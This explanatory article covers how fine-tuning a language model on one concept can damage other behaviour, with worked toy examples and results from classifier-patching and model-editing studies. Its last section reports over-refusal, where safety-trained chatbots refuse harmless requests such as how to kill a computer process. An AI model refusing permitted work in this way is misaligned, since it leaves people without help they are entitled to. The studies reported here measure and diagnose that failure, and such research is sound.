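# How teaching a language model one concept can break its other behaviour

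## Teaching a concept to a trained model

In language model training, interference is the damage that teaching a model one behaviour does to its other behaviours. The standard example is a sentiment classifier, which labels sentences positive, negative or neutral. The classifier labels "I'm Muslim" negative. Its developer fixes this error by training it further on neutral sentences that mention religion, but the classifier then labels "I love Islam" neutral as well. This second change was unwanted, and the correction did not require it. Developers correct the large models behind chatbots in much the same way, so the problem affects them too.

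### Training and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes probabilities, usually for the next word or a missing word. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers. BERT-base, a 2018 Google model that researchers used in many early experiments, has about 110 million parameters.

Original training sets these numbers. The training program takes a passage, hides a word, and compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually stood there. The comparison yields the loss, a single number that is large when the model gave the right answer little probability. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of that probability. The program then computes the gradient, which records for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that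 lowers the loss. One such gradient step is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together, $L$ for the loss on the current examples, $\nabla L$ for its gradient, and $\eta$, the learning rate, for a small number that fixes the size of the step. Original training repeats the step over a very large body of text.

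Fine-tuning resumes this procedure on a smaller set of chosen examples, starting from the parameters from original training. In an invented example, the classifier gives "I'm Muslim" a probability of 0.70 for negative, 0.20 for neutral and 0.10 for positive, and the developer labels it neutral. The loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. If training raises the probability of neutral to 0.90, the loss falls to about 0.11 and the classifier gives the answer the developer wanted. This calculation doesn't include "I love Islam", but the classifier uses the adjusted parameters for that sentence and every other one.

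A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, and usually one label is right. A model that writes text builds its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece from its probabilities and adding it to the text so far, and a request may have thousands of acceptable replies. Developers correct a classifier with labelled sentences, and a text-writing model with requests and good replies, or with pairs of replies and a judgement about which is better. Most of the early research was on classifiers, because their wrong answers are easy to count.

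### What a concept is

The vocabulary for this problem comes largely from Khani and Ribeiro's *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models* (2023), which proposed a method for correcting language models with several people's help. The method is called CoAlign in the published version and CoDev in the preprint, *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023).

A concept here relates a set of inputs to the behaviour wanted on them. One example is "Religion does not connote sentiment". Another, from the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, is that whatever is true of every member of a group is true of every member of a subgroup. For example, "All cats like tuna" entails "All small cats like tuna". Formally, concept $i$ has a probability distribution $P_i$ over inputs, and an input $x$ belongs to the concept if $P_i(x) > 0$. For the religion concept, $P_i$ might give non-zero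 probability only to sentences that contain religious words. A function $f$ gives the right answer $f(x)$ for every input $x$.

The original data is everything that went into the model's training before the developer taught it the new concept. Khani and Ribeiro represent it by a labelled dataset $D_0$, for instance of film reviews, drawn from a distribution $P_0$. (A classifier built on a model like BERT has also learned from a great deal of general text before it sees any review, so the original data in the full sense is wider than $D_0$.) With $k$ concepts to teach, the aim is a model $\hat f$ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

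$$\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k} \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_i}\big[\hat f(x)\neq f(x)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the model's answer $\hat f(x)$ differs from the right answer and 0 when they agree. $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_i}$ is the average over inputs drawn from $P_i$, so each term is an error rate. The sum covers the original data ($i=0$) and the $k$ concepts, and the fraction in front turns it into an average of the $k+1$ error rates.

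Every term carries equal weight, so a narrow concept about religion counts for as much as all of the original data. For example, with one concept, a model that errs on 8% of original inputs and 40% of concept inputs has an average error of 24%. A correction that cuts the concept error to 2% but raises the original error to 12% brings the average down to 7%. This is a large improvement in the average, even though errors have risen by half on inputs the developer never meant to affect. The formula states the aim well enough, but anyone looking for interference has to check its terms separately.

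A patch is a change to a trained model that corrects one behaviour, and the usual patch is fine-tuning on examples of a concept. Khani and Ribeiro assume that the person writing it cannot list every input the concept covers, but can supply a few and can judge whether any given sentence belongs to the concept and how it should be labelled. Their small pilot study casts some doubt on the last assumption. Four users, three of them with no background in AI, each worked on a concept for five to seven rounds. One began with sentences about Islam that the classifier already labelled correctly, and only later found "Alice practices Islam daily", which the classifier labelled negative. As the sentences moved towards the edge of each concept, all four users reached cases where they no longer knew the right label.

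In the running example, the patch might contain "Alice practices Islam" and "Marco goes to the mosque", both neutral. However many such sentences it contains, they fit a cruder rule, or shortcut, as well as they fit the concept. The shortcut is that every sentence with a religious word is neutral, which is wrong for "I love Islam". Under the concept, that sentence is positive because "love" adds sentiment and the religion adds none.

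Khani and Ribeiro present this case as an illustration, without measurements. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) observed a very similar case in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*. They took a sentiment classifier built on RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT with about 355 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on sentences such as "I am an undocumented new hire", which it had wrongly called negative. Afterwards the classifier often answered "neutral" even to strongly positive or negative statements about immigration, including "I oppose the Muslim ban".

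### Early patches to text classifiers

Adding neutral sentences to correct a biased classifier goes back at least to *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018). The paper describes a classifier that scored comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages for toxicity, meaning rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. The classifier gave high scores to sentences like "I am a gay man" because the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all 127,820 training comments. For the identity terms with the most lopsided counts, the researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, enough to bring the share of toxic examples for each term down to the share in the whole training set.

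Dixon and colleagues compared three versions of the classifier: the original, the corrected one, and a control with 4,620 random passages. They measured overall performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The correction barely changed AUC on ordinary comments, from 0.960 to 0.959. On 77,000 artificial sentences about identity groups, half of them toxic, it raised AUC from 0.952 to 0.960, while the control scored 0.946. The gaps between identity terms in how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless sentences shrank by about 29% in total. They say the correction reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

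Those artificial sentences included ones like "I hate all" followed by an identity term, so a classifier that had learned to accept any comment containing an identity term would have done badly on them. This makes the result more reassuring than the figure for ordinary comments alone. But Dixon and colleagues trained each version of a small neural network on its full dataset, so the original comments were present throughout training. Fine-tuning an already trained model on the 4,620 passages alone would have been a much harder test.

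Companies were already making corrections of this kind routinely. *AutoNLU* (2021) describes linguists who maintained virtual assistants by writing "data patches" (added or relabelled training examples), often by hand and without tools to help them.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a systematic way to find faults, which the early work had lacked. CheckList tests a model by its inputs and outputs alone, a practice borrowed from software engineering. A tester writes a template such as "I am a [group] [noun]", fills it with many words, and counts the failures. A BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews had 92.7% accuracy on its ordinary test set, yet it always labelled the template sentence negative for "black", "atheist", "gay" and "lesbian", and positive for "Asian" and "straight". The fine-tuning data had only positive and negative labels, which partly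 explains why the model didn't label these sentences neutral, but hardly explains why it labelled some groups negative and others positive. Three commercial classifiers passed this test but failed many others.

CheckList finds faults but does not repair them. However, its tests are labelled examples, so they can also serve as training data. Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* (2022) makes this point about the next tool, Ribeiro and Lundberg's AdaTest. A large language model (GPT-3 in their experiments) proposes test sentences, a person keeps the valid ones, and the developer fine-tunes the faulty classifier on the failures. The search for failures then starts again, because the first repair often overcorrects.

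Ribeiro and Lundberg measured how much the repetition matters. They used RoBERTa-Large models for sentiment analysis and duplicate-question detection, and chose six topics per task on which the model often failed. They patched the models by training them on either 50 examples per topic from CheckList's templates or the sentences AdaTest had gathered over roughly three or four rounds, 42 to 56 per topic on average. They mixed each patch with an equal amount of original training data to protect what the model already knew. The template patches often pushed other topics above a 20% failure rate, while the AdaTest patches rarely did. Training on only the sentences from AdaTest's first round also tended to break other topics. Accuracy after training on all six topics was as follows:

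| Test set | Before | Template patch | AdaTest patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, ordinary test set | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Duplicate questions, harder outside set (PAWS) | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, ordinary test set | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment, harder outside set (DynaSent) | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

In the second row, the template patch lowered the duplicate-question model's score by 11.5 points on PAWS but by less than one point on the ordinary test set. Mixing in original data did not prevent the damage. Ribeiro and Lundberg acknowledge that their own patches may have caused faults that none of these tests caught.

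They also watched a software team use the tool on a classifier that picks out tasks in emails and meeting notes. After the team taught it that "the experiment will be run next week" is a task, the classifier began to count "the event will be attended by the dean" as one too. The team found the error in the next round of testing and corrected it.

All of this early evidence comes from models that are tiny by present standards and choose from a handful of labels. It shows that patches can do this kind of damage, but not how often they do so in a large text-writing model.

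### Why developers still patch by training

A developer with a faulty model has alternatives to fine-tuning. The developer can write rules that catch certain inputs before the model answers, but people phrase things in too many ways for a list of patterns to cover, and *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022) calls such rules brittle. The developer can also repeat the original training with better data, as Dixon and colleagues could with a small network, but doing this for every complaint about a large model costs too much. Fine-tuning on a few examples is a middle option. *Fast Few-shot Debugging for NLU Test Suites* (2022) notes that it lets the developer correct the model without going through the whole original training set again.

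Khani and Ribeiro worked mainly on classifiers and only sketch how their approach might extend to models that write text, which need a different kind of example. A user would say whether a reply fits the concept, a small model would learn to predict that judgement, and the main model would train on the predictions. This resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, but with a separate small model for each concept instead of a single one for everything.

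Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, a position paper mostly by NVIDIA researchers, that correcting faults as users report them is still common practice. Their detailed cases come from self-driving cars, but they include language models in their argument. Their main objection is to the number of repair rounds this takes. Suppose a model has 100 distinct faults, one of them, picked at random, comes up in each round, and every repair succeeds. Fixing them all takes an expected 100 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100) rounds, or about 519, because the last few faults take so long to come up. If the faults fall into ten equal groups and one repair can fix a whole group, the expected number drops to about 59, even when only half of the repairs work. The calculation assumes that no repair undoes an earlier one. Chang and colleagues add that in practice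 each retraining can also cause regressions, which are inputs that the model handled acceptably before the change and mishandles after it.

Even so, Chang and colleagues do not want developers to give up patching. A targeted fix is quick and cheap to make, fits how companies already respond to incidents, and soon shows progress. They accept that an urgent failure in a product people already use needs an immediate patch.

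## When a changed answer counts as interference

Even a successful patch changes answers, since that is what it is for, and a list of the changed answers doesn't show which of them are damage. Let $\hat f_{\text{old}}$ be the model before the patch, $\hat f_{\text{new}}$ the model after it, and $f$ the function that gives the right answers. An input $x$ is a regression if

$$\hat f_{\text{old}}(x)=f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad\hat f_{\text{new}}(x)\neq f(x)$$

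A regression counts as interference if $x$ belongs to the original data or to another concept, and the examples of the new concept caused the change. The examples caused it if the model would still have given the right answer after the same amount of further training without them. Dixon and colleagues could make this kind of comparison because they trained a control with random Wikipedia passages in place of the chosen ones.

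"I love Islam" meets all these conditions. It belongs to the religion concept because it contains a religious word, and it also belongs to Khani and Ribeiro's example concept, that "love X" is positive. The two concepts don't conflict on this sentence, since anyone who understands both would label it positive.

### Changes that resemble interference

The table shows how a classifier might answer before and after the religion patch. The first three sentences come from Khani and Ribeiro, and the other three are invented.

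| What happened | Sentence | Before | After | Why it belongs here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended change | "I'm Muslim" | negative | neutral | The developer set out to correct the old answer |
| Interference | "I love Islam" | positive | neutral | The old answer was right, and the patch broke it |
| Literal disagreement | "Alice practices radical Islam" | negative | neutral | One user wants "neutral", another wants "negative" |
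| Overfitting | "Fatima is fasting for Ramadan" | negative | negative | The classifier learned the concept only for the phrasings in the patch |
| Forgetting | "The plot made no sense" | negative | neutral | The classifier lost something it had learned from film reviews |
| Random change | "The hotel was all right" | neutral | positive | The answer also flips when the developer retrains without the patch |

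Overfitting leaves an old error uncorrected, so a developer who looks only at changed answers will miss it. Khani and Ribeiro found both overfitting and shortcuts in the duplicate-question classifier that Ribeiro and Lundberg had already debugged with AdaTest. The concept was that "a positive person" means the same as "a person who is not negative". The debugged classifier overfitted, because it still failed to match "How can I become a blind person?" with a question about becoming someone who has lost his vision. It also used a shortcut, wrongly matching "How can I become a mysterious person?" with "How can I become someone with no mystery?" The second error is a regression only if the classifier got that pair right before the debugging.

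Forgetting is interference with the original data, and Khani and Ribeiro also class it that way. The table includes it because people often treat it as a separate problem.

Random changes are harder to rule out. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) describes fine-tuned models that reach about the same accuracy with different seeds but still differ on individual test items. A changed answer on one sentence after one training run is therefore weak evidence of interference.

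### The old answer

The definition assumes that the old answer was right. Suppose the classifier treats "love" as positive wherever it occurs, so it labels "I'd love to see that mosque closed" positive. After the patch, it labels the sentence neutral. The right label is negative, so the patch replaced one error with another, which is not a regression. The same crude rule may have been the only reason the classifier got "I love Islam" right. Losing that answer would still count as a regression, even if it was right by luck, because the definition depends only on the answers and not on how the model reached them.

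The right answers stay the same when a patch corrects an error, but they change when a patch brings a model up to date with the world. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) examine this second case in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. Model editing means changing what a model outputs for a given prompt, such as "Beyoncé's latest album is". Researchers sort other facts into those that should change along with the edited one and those that should stay the same, and a change in the second group would be interference. Hase and colleagues argue that often nobody can tell which facts belong in which group. If a reliable source reports that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so it is unclear what probability the edited model should give to Obama being American. Ordinary edits raise the same difficulty. If the British prime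 minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, the new address could be almost anywhere.

Hase and colleagues generated sentences from the facts in Wikidata, a public database, and trained a language model on them from scratch. To get a standard for judging edits, they fitted a Bayesian statistical model to the same sentences and used it to compute the exact probability that each related fact should have after an edit. The language model's probabilities consistently diverged from these targets. The researchers could compute the targets only because they had built the small world that the sentences describe. A developer who updates a deployed model has to decide case by case which old answers the new fact has made obsolete before counting a change in any of them as damage or success.

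### The person who judges

The definition also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. In the pilot study by Khani and Ribeiro, all four users eventually came across sentences they could not label. The user who chose sentiment and Islam started from three sentences: "Lewis is a terrorist", labelled negative, and "Alice practices Islam" and "Marco goes to the mosque", both labelled neutral. CoAlign trained a small local model on this user's sentences alone. It then searched for sentences that the local model and the full, global model labelled differently, and the user decided which label was wrong. The local model labelled "Alice is a radical Islamist" neutral, and the user judged that label wrong.

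The early rounds also produced "Alice practices radical Islam", which differs by one word from one of the user's starting sentences. By the last rounds, the suggestions included "Alice prays for ISIS" and "Lewis is Muslim extremist". It is hard to say whether "Alice prays for ISIS" expresses a negative sentiment or reports, in neutral words, something most readers condemn. The user who worked on toxicity and gender started with "men are superior to women" (toxic) and eventually reached "Men have caused most of the wars".

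Khani and Ribeiro interpret the users' uncertainty as a sign that the users had settled the clear part of each concept and reached its edge. That is plausible, but a study of four people without a comparison group can't establish it. Either way, if even a concept's owner has no answer for an input, $f$ has no value there, and a changed label is not interference. Khani and Ribeiro accordingly leave out test items with unclear labels when they count broken answers.

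People's standards can also move while they apply them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports a study in which nine programmers graded the output of a language model that picked out names of people, brands and other entities from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the output, but had to start grading to find out what those criteria were. Two at first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After they saw how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One participant twice gave bad grades to outputs they didn't think were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. The paper calls such shifts "criteria drift".

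It is an open question whether drift is a change of mind or a discovery. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) observed something similar and asks how far people are merely reacting to the particular outputs they see. Participants in *iRULER* (2026) used concrete pieces of writing to find logical flaws in their own grading rules and then sharpened the rules, which looks more like discovery. Plain inconsistency makes the question harder to settle. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators (the people who label data), cites a 2025 result by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

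If a developer graded the old model's answers in March and grades the new model's in June, some of the apparent regressions will come from changes in the developer's grading. To avoid this, the same person has to judge both sets of answers together, by the same criteria and preferably without knowing which model gave which answer.

### More than one right answer

The deepest objection is that $f$ does not exist for tasks like sentiment and toxicity, because people legitimately differ. Khani and Ribeiro acknowledge that a sentence in these tasks can have several acceptable labels, but they set this aside and assume one true function. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a paper on detecting sexism in Arabic, summarises the case against that assumption. Researchers used to treat disagreement as noise and remove it by majority vote, but in some tasks it persists no matter how many more ratings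 they collect.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the alternative into a formula. The label that person $i$ believes to be right for item $j$ is

$$\mu_{ij}=\mu_j+\delta_{ij}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the reading that people share and $\delta_{ij}$ is the stable difference in how this person reads this item. A single right answer exists when the $\delta_{ij}$ are all zero. In their illustration, one annotator always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does. Each is consistent, so neither has made a mistake. With "Whatever you say, boss", both annotators hold that sarcasm is offensive, but one of them regularly fails to notice it. That is an error by the annotator's own standard.

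Chew and colleagues tried the idea on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other and written down their reasons. Two months later, the annotators reviewed everyone's labels and reasons, including their own. When Chew and colleagues counted every departure from the consensus label as an error, ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of an error that other pairs had, partly because the labelling itself was used to identify the ambiguous pairs. When they counted only the labels that annotators later rejected as their own mistakes, the odds for ambiguous pairs were 0.68 times those for other pairs. So a patched classifier that moves away from the consensus on an ambiguous pair may only have moved to another defensible reading. The study had only four annotators, but its task sounds much more objective than judging sentiment.

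However, much recorded disagreement is of a different kind. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) points out that people also differ because some misread the text. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) adds that some misunderstand the guidelines or lose attention. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, sorts each disagreement by its source. Some are annotation errors, and some are only apparent, because both answers are correct. Others follow from an earlier disagreement, as when two people who differ on whether a comment is toxic also differ on whom it attacks. Only the remaining disagreements would be literal ones, in which no model can satisfy both people.

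How much of the disagreement between annotators is personal depends on the task. According to Xu and Jurgens, political and racial attitudes are associated with differences in toxicity labels, but demographic traits do not consistently explain differences in sentiment labels. *Subjective Isms?* (2024) argues that the personal part is smaller than it seems even in abusive language, because whether a statement is racist depends on social norms that are stable at a given time and place, and only the degree of offence varies between readers. On this view, "Muslims are violent" has a right label even if readers differ in how much it upsets them. Norms still leave some cases unclear. The annotators in *Fair and Argumentative Language Modeling for Computational Argumentation* (2022) disagreed about Islamophobia mostly where a text distinguished between Islam and Muslims, for example where the writer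 claimed to have no issue with the religion but criticised its followers.

A developer can also create a single right answer by writing one down. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) found that annotators of toxic language agreed considerably more when they had specific criteria. But agreement between labels given with the criteria and labels given without them was even lower than agreement among the labels given without them. The criteria apparently made annotators more consistent but also produced a different standard from the one people apply on their own.

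Khani and Ribeiro respond to the objection by saying that CoAlign can reveal literal disagreements, though it cannot resolve them. Whenever a user teaches a new concept, CoAlign compares the updated global model with the local models of all earlier users and asks for labels where their answers now differ. Suppose the update makes the global model answer "neutral" to "Alice practices radical Islam", while an earlier user's local model answers "negative" and that user confirms the label. If the new user, shown the same sentence, also says "negative", the update overgeneralized and another example should correct it. If the new user insists on "neutral", more training data won't help, and the two users have to talk, vote, or accept a model that reflects both views.

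The reply is fair, but it works only if both people see the same sentence, and Khani and Ribeiro did not test it on users who really disagreed. It also suggests a way to repair the definition, by letting $f$ belong to a named person or a stated policy. The same change can then be interference for one user and an improvement for another. The repair makes no difference for a sentence like "I love Islam", because hardly anyone would disagree about its label.

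### Bananas and corn

Khani and Ribeiro argue that interference can also help refine a concept. They imagine a world in which only bananas are yellow, where a user teaches a model to recognise bananas and it learns to go by colour alone. Tests on other objects will not reveal a fault, because none of them are yellow. Then another user introduces corn, which is also yellow. The model may keep calling yellow things bananas and fail to learn corn, or it may start calling bananas corn, which is interference. Either error shows that colour was a shortcut and that the model now needs another feature, such as shape.

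Combining the two sets of examples may not be enough. If every banana in the training pictures lies on a kitchen table and every ear of corn stands in a field, a model can separate them by the background without learning anything about either plant. The users have to supply examples that mark the boundary between the two concepts, such as corn on the kitchen table.

In the religion example, the local model trained on neutral religious sentences and the patched global model may both have learned to label any sentence with a religious word neutral. Both then label "I love Islam" neutral. Comparing the two models shows no difference even though both are wrong, which Khani and Ribeiro call false agreement. A local model for "love X" is unlikely to share this shortcut. It labels the sentence positive, and this disagreement brings the sentence to the attention of a user, whose correction also improves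 the religion concept.

There is a little evidence that teaching a second concept can help the first. Khani and Ribeiro taught the duplicate-question classifier about synonyms, and then also that "less X" means "more" of X's opposite. They hand-labelled 50 test items on which the second lesson changed the classifier's answer. With CoAlign's training examples, the second concept corrected 20 answers about synonyms and broke 9. With AdaTest's examples, it corrected 18 and broke 18. The sample is small, and the two concepts are so closely related that the corrections may have come from what they share rather than from an exposed shortcut. The corrected answers are not interference. The broken ones are useful only if someone notices them and repairs the cause. Otherwise, users are left with new errors, such as confusing bananas with corn.

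### Text with no single right answer

A model that writes text rarely gives the same reply twice, so a changed answer means almost nothing by itself. The label has to give way to a judgement $J(x,y)$, which is 1 if reply $y$ to request $x$ is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. What a patch can damage is then the share of acceptable replies,

$$a(x)=\Pr_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[J(x,y)=1\big]$$

where $p(\cdot\mid x)$ stands for the model's probabilities over replies. Say a developer trains a chatbot to write about religion in neutral terms, and a user then asks for a warm greeting for a neighbour's Eid party. Before the patch, 97 of 100 replies were acceptable. Afterwards only 80 are, because the others read like an encyclopedia entry. This is the generated-text version of "I love Islam". If all 100 replies had changed their wording and 97 were still acceptable, there would be no interference.

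Whether a changed answer counts as interference now depends on $J$, which could be a person, a written policy, or another language model that applies the policy. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied model judges applying OpenAI's model spec, a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests in which two legitimate values conflict. In one, a user who is about to face the board wants a paragraph saying, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. A patch that makes a model add a caveat here has damaged its obedience to instructions or improved its honesty, depending on which principle comes first.

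The policy did not always settle such cases. All five OpenAI models tested failed to comply with the spec on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of requests where the five models differed strongly from each other. Zhang and colleagues examined such cases and found principles in the spec that contradict each other, as well as wording open to several readings. No patch can satisfy two contradictory principles, so a failure there shouldn't count as interference.

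The three judges, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each had the full text of the spec. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Much of the disagreement came from how the judges interpreted the principles. The requests were deliberately hard, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher.

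A single model judge is also inconsistent. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had model judges rate the same reply ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. If exactly one in five differs and the ratings are independent, two ratings of an unchanged reply both match that score only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). A developer who rates the old and new replies once each would therefore see many regressions that never happened.

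Averaging several ratings reduces this noise but doesn't help if the judge is badly chosen. The usual way to choose a judge is to collect several human ratings for each reply, merge them into a single label, and pick the judge that matches the labels most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) shows that this method can pick a poor judge when the criteria are ambiguous or the raters disagree on principle. In its experiments, the judge chosen this way performed up to 34% worse than one chosen by methods that allow for more than one right rating.

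## Rules learned too broadly from the patch examples

Every label in the religion patch is correct, but the shortcut fits those labels as well as the concept does. Training moves the classifier towards whichever rule lowers the loss most, which can easily be the shortcut.

### A toy classifier

An invented classifier, small enough to work out by hand, shows how this happens. It gives each label a score. Neutral always gets 0.5, the word "love" gives positive a score of 2, and a religious word gives negative a score of 1.5. All other scores are 0. The classifier turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which is standard in language models:

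$$p(\text{label})=\frac{e^{s(\text{label})}}{e^{s(\text{negative})}+e^{s(\text{neutral})}+e^{s(\text{positive})}}$$

where $s$ is the score. For "I'm Muslim", negative wins with a probability of 0.63, which is the error the developer wants to fix. For "I love Islam", positive wins with 0.55.

Repair A sets the religious word's negative score to 0, so religion no longer counts as bad. Repair B, the shortcut, leaves that score unchanged and adds 3 to the neutral score whenever a religious word occurs.

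| | Answer to "I'm Muslim" | Loss on "I'm Muslim" | Answer to "I love Islam" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | negative (0.63) | 1.46 | positive (0.55) |
| Repair A | neutral (0.45) | 0.79 | positive (0.74) |
| Repair B | neutral (0.86) | 0.15 | neutral (0.74) |

Both repairs fix "I'm Muslim", but only Repair B breaks "I love Islam". Training still favours Repair B, because it makes the classifier more confident of the right answer on the patch data and so has a much lower loss there. Adding "Marco goes to the mosque" to the patch doesn't change this, because that sentence gets the same scores as "I'm Muslim".

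A stronger version of Repair A doesn't close the gap either. However far the religious word's score for negative falls, positive keeps its score of 0, so the probability of neutral on "I'm Muslim" can't rise above 0.62. To raise it further, training has to increase neutral's score or lower positive's, and either change reduces positive's lead on "I love Islam". Real training would shift all the scores a little at each step and end with a mixture of the two repairs, and the longer it ran on these sentences, the more it would raise neutral's score.

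Adding "I love Islam", labelled positive, to the patch separates the two repairs. Its loss is 0.31 under Repair A and 1.81 under Repair B. Averaged with "I'm Muslim", the loss is 0.55 for Repair A and 0.98 for Repair B, so training now favours Repair A, the correct one. More generally, the patch needs sentences that contain a religious word but should not be labelled neutral.

### Shortcuts in patches that looked finished

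Khani and Ribeiro revisited the six concepts that Ribeiro and Lundberg had reported as fixed in the duplicate-question classifier. They started CoAlign from the same AdaTest examples and quickly found about five more kinds of error per concept, with many failures of each kind.

One of these concepts was that a modifier changes a question's meaning, so "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" are different questions. The debugged classifier also treated "Is he an artist?" and "Is he an artist among other people?" as different, although the extra words add almost nothing. It had apparently learned that any added words make a new question. Yet it still matched "Is Joe Bennett a famous court case?" with the same question about a famous American court case, where the added adjective does matter. The same set of correct examples had produced a rule that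 was too broad for some pairs and too narrow for others. The finding identifies kinds of error but doesn't measure how often users would run into them.

Khani and Ribeiro measured the problem in a second experiment with deliberately misleading patch data. The concept covered Amazon reviews that contain "battery life" or "my skin". In the biased part of the data, every battery review was positive and every skin review was negative. Each label was correct for its review, but a classifier could predict them all from the product alone.

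They started with a weak BERT classifier that had seen only reviews containing the word "install". One copy received further reviews drawn at random from the biased set, to imitate ordinary data collection. The other copy went through CoAlign, which began with ten biased reviews, five of each kind, and added ten examples in each of five rounds. A larger model, 98.6% accurate on its own validation data, supplied the labels in place of a human user. Accuracy afterwards was as follows:

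| | Biased reviews | All battery and skin reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 86.7% | 82.6% |
| Ordinary data collection | 98.6% | 80.7% |
| CoAlign | 94.9% | 94.5% |

Ordinary data collection gained almost 12 points on data like the patch, so a developer who tested only on such data would have preferred it. On the whole concept, it lost about 2 points. That loss is close to Khani and Ribeiro's margins of error (1.7 and 1.6 points), so the safer reading is that the patch taught the classifier nothing useful about the concept. CoAlign gained about 12 points on the whole concept, well outside those margins.

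CoAlign did better because GPT-3, which wrote its new examples, soon produced reviews without the bias, such as complaints about batteries. The comparison is somewhat uneven because ordinary data collection had no access to such reviews. The experiment therefore mostly measures the value of getting them, and is weaker evidence about how CoAlign chooses examples. The bias was also extreme, and the simulated user was never unsure of a label.

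### Refusals of harmless requests

Developers of chatbots fine-tune them on harmful requests paired with refusals. These examples are correct, but they also fit a broader rule, such as refusing anything that mentions killing. A chatbot that learns such a rule refuses harmless requests because they look like harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

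XSTest, from 2023, was the first test set for this problem. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories and showed that models refused plainly safe requests whose wording resembled unsafe ones. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts. The OR-Bench paper compared 32 models and found that the safer ones tended to over-refuse more.

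Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and tracked how each model changed during training. Comparing finished models can't show that safety training causes them to refuse harmless prompts, because the models differ in many other ways. As training went on, the models refused more of both the harmful prompts and the harmless look-alikes. By the end, the two larger models (7 and 8 billion parameters) gave safe replies to more than 90% of harmful prompts but also refused more than 20% of the look-alikes. In the smallest model, the probability of a refusal temporarily rose to about 10% even on ordinary prompts like "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms".

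Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, suggest that models learn to associate every part of a harmful training request with refusal, including the harmless parts. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the harmless phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video". To test this explanation, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove only the harm. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one legally and securely.

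They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had already been modified to remove its refusals. Before this training, it refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, but also 96% of requests that only loosely resembled the originals. This result means little, because a model trained only on refusals learns to refuse in general. In a more useful test, harmless examples had four-fifths of the weight in the loss, and the model refused 71% of the close rewrites and 45% of the loose ones. Refusals therefore depended on how much innocent wording a request shared with the training data.

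A single word can also make a model refuse a harmless prompt. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model had refused and replaced one word with a synonym that has no association with harm. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points across eight open models, while replacing an unimportant word in the same way changed it by at most 2 points. They had selected the word most likely to matter in each prompt, so 28 points is near the most that one substitution can achieve. The models still refused most of the prompts, so the rule they follow is broader than a list of forbidden words.

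### Over-refusal in recent models

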